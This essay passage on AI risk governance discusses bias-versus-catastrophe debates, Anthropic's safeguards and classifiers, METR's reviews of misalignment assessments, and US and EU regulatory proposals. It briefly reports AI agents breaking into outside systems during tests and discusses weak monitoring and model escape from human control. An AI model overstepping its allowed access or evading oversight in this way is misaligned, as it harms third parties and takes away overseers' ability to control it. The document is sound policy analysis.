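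Whether a quick reaction is enough depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose a new kind of AI-assisted fraud doubles every week. If the observatory needs six weeks to notice and stop it, the fraud will be 64 times as large as when it began. That may be tolerable for fraud, since banks can return money, but not for an infectious disease, which would keep spreading after the developer switched off the model.

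### Whether future harm displaces present bias

The engineer also worries that ambitious rules give people a false sense of having acted while ordinary problems go neglected. Researchers on bias have made a similar complaint for years. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, which did not happen. Timnit Gebru, who had tested face-analysis programs for Gender Shades, wrote a reply with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They said the letter focused on hypothetical risks and neglected harm that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and reinforcing discrimination.

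Attention, money and officials' time are limited, so a focus on catastrophic risks could displace work on immediate harms. The best direct evidence concerns only the public's attention. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi describe three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about bias or misinformation, which still worried them more.

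Reading a few headlines is different from allocating a regulator's budget, so the experiments don't show whether institutions can attend to both kinds of harm. Recent laws offer only weak evidence. The EU has postponed its duties on systems that score applicants, but not its duties on general-purpose models. That pattern is consistent with displacement, but lawmakers attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards. Colorado dropped its duty to prevent discrimination amid worries about overregulation and did not replace it with a rule about catastrophes.

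Some researchers reject the division. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, observe that fairness researchers had themselves called for anticipating harms rather than just responding to them. The group included Krueger, who later wrote with Casper, and Shalaleh Rismani, who helped compile the five kinds of algorithmic harm described earlier.

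Chan and colleagues identify four characteristics that make a system more agentic: reaching a goal without being told how, affecting the world without a person in between, acting as if it pursues a measurable objective, and planning over a long period. A system that reads papers and writes a literature review, for example, is more agentic than a search engine that only finds the papers. Chan and colleagues expect more agentic systems to cause harm that is delayed, spread across society and often worst for marginalised people, and they insist that the humans involved remain responsible.

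If a bank replaced its loan score with an AI agent that set terms, contacted borrowers and pursued debts, the agent could treat the district unfairly in many more ways, and auditors would have to examine a long series of actions instead of one decision. Better records of what AI agents do would make both discrimination and more dangerous behaviour easier to find.

### Precaution inside a company

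AI companies have adopted some precautions without waiting for governments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy named dangerous capabilities, such as significantly helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and required stricter safeguards once a model had them.

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these stricter safeguards, though it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. It said it could no longer clearly rule this out, which it had done for earlier models. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had help from Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The result was hard to dismiss, although the groups were small and a better plan does not mean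 that someone could acquire a weapon.

The safeguards included measures to prevent theft of the model's weights. They also included classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic released the model and, as a precaution, restricted only a narrow range of uses, much as the bank could use a doubtful system only for small loans.

Even a narrow restriction affects far more innocent people than dangerous ones, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose that 10 in 10 million requests about biology come from people who want to cause harm. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would stop 9 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. If even one of the nine could have led to an epidemic, the wrongly blocked requests are a small burden by comparison, though a researcher who loses an afternoon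 might find the restriction absurd.

The classifiers also need monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest assessment, says Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. The company then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was probably right to add the safeguards in 2025, but for part of the time they protected people less than the company believed.

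A company can also withdraw precautions it adopted voluntarily. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic for abandoning, in the third version of its policy, its commitments to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defends the change as necessary for flexibility and lists safety decisions that were expensive for the company, including its strong biological safeguards. Both can be right about the facts. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but outsiders cannot rely on a commitment that the company can drop when it becomes inconvenient.

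A company's diagnosis of a failure affects what it does next, as the incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems during tests show. Calvin also objects to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests. Engineers could correct the settings and continue if that were the whole explanation, but not if the models would also behave recklessly elsewhere. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and in September 2026 it judged the models' behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have reported slowing some training to improve safety.

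### METR's reviews and the burden of proof

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an assessment of misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous assessment. Because a company that assesses its own models has a conflict of interest, Anthropic invited METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, to review its work.

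In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than that Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. They called Anthropic's assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

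A rating of "low" is less reassuring the more often the same methods would give it to a dangerous model. Suppose people think a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before it is assessed, and the assessment rates 95% of safe models "low". A "low" rating should then reduce their estimate to about 1% if the assessment would also rate 10% of dangerous models "low", but only to about 7% if it would rate 60% of them "low". These numbers are invented, but METR's doubts about detection are a reason to think the second case is closer to the truth.

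The review therefore supports different decisions depending on who has the burden of proof. If a government must show that a model is dangerous before restricting it, the review gives the government no grounds to act. If a company must confidently show that its model is safe, the assessment falls short, even though the reviewers think the model probably is safe. A middle rule would let the company continue if the risk is probably low, but require better evidence before it trains or uses a much more capable model. That would suit METR's reasoning, because reassurance based on a model's limited abilities no longer holds once those limits are gone.

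METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), reached a similar conclusion about another danger, that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage the risks. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. By that standard, a plausible crossing should also be enough. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best tests of the ability to speed up AI research had also become too easy for the results to distinguish one strong model from another.

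Outsiders can't easily check these judgements. The October review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. METR had much more access for the November work, but the public got less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

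Ajeya Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, argues that it is too early to talk mainly about verifying companies' claims. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and companies' claims are often too vague to test. Cotra wants investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can disagree with their conclusions and competitors can copy safeguards that work. Redactions make both harder. A regulator could see the confidential material without publishing it, but the public would then have to trust the regulator's judgement as well as METR's.

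### Proposals to slow or control development

In the second half of 2026, several groups proposed rules to require such assessments or to slow development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, Amodei set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under the plan, leading developers would have to assess risks, let outsiders test their models and accept evaluators inside the company, and the government could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

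Amodei opposes a general pause. The proposed 90-day wait is narrower than that, and it starts earlier than most product rules because it covers a model that the company uses internally before customers have seen it. Its value depends on what evaluators can do in that time. They could repeat existing tests, but they probably could not invent a reliable test for misalignment. A wait that started and ended automatically would postpone the danger without reducing it much.

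David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for example by supporting rules that only large firms can afford. There are some grounds for suspicion. Mowshowitz says an earlier, leaked bill drafted by Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin thought the bill would also have made it extremely hard for the government to block a model.

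Still, the plan could be good even if it serves the company's interests. A waiting period only for the most advanced developers would slow Anthropic and give smaller rivals time to catch up. The charge of self-interest would be much stronger if the final law applied the same expensive tests to start-ups, let companies choose their own evaluators, or demanded near-certain proof before the government could intervene. Officials could check a bill for these three provisions without guessing at anyone's motives.

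On November 16, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisory group published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They would let lower-risk applications progress faster and require stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that make it, and to learn from failures and near misses. The emphasis on reversibility fits the case for option value, but the advisers do not say how to decide when a deployment is too hard to reverse.

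Congress had three major AI proposals by December 4, 2026, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways.

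| Proposal | Approval | Testing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Government could block risky training | By outsiders, including evaluators inside companies | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |
| EU advisers' statement | Not requested | Stronger for high-risk or hard-to-reverse deployments | Slower progress for the same deployments |
| FRONTIER Act | Government could block dangerous models | Government evaluations | While a model is blocked |
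| MONITOR Act | Required before release | Government evaluations | Until approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government could block dangerous models | Government evaluators inside companies | Government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of the five mainly requires repair, but all would encourage it. A developer whose model is blocked has to correct the fault or abandon the model, and liability under the SAFE AI Act would give developers a reason to fix faults before anyone complained. The EU advisers' safeguards and incident reports would also help developers find faults to repair.

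The difference between requiring approval and being able to block a model is largest when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose companies finish 12 advanced models in a year and the regulator can properly test four. If it only has the power to block, the other eight go on sale unless someone finds signs of danger. If the law requires approval, those eight wait, including any that are harmless and useful. Requiring approval protects people better against missed harm, but only a well-funded regulator could do it without needlessly delaying many models.

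Speed is also a problem for the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the UN panel's estimate still held, the tasks that models could handle by then would be 6 to 23 times as complex as when lawmakers voted.
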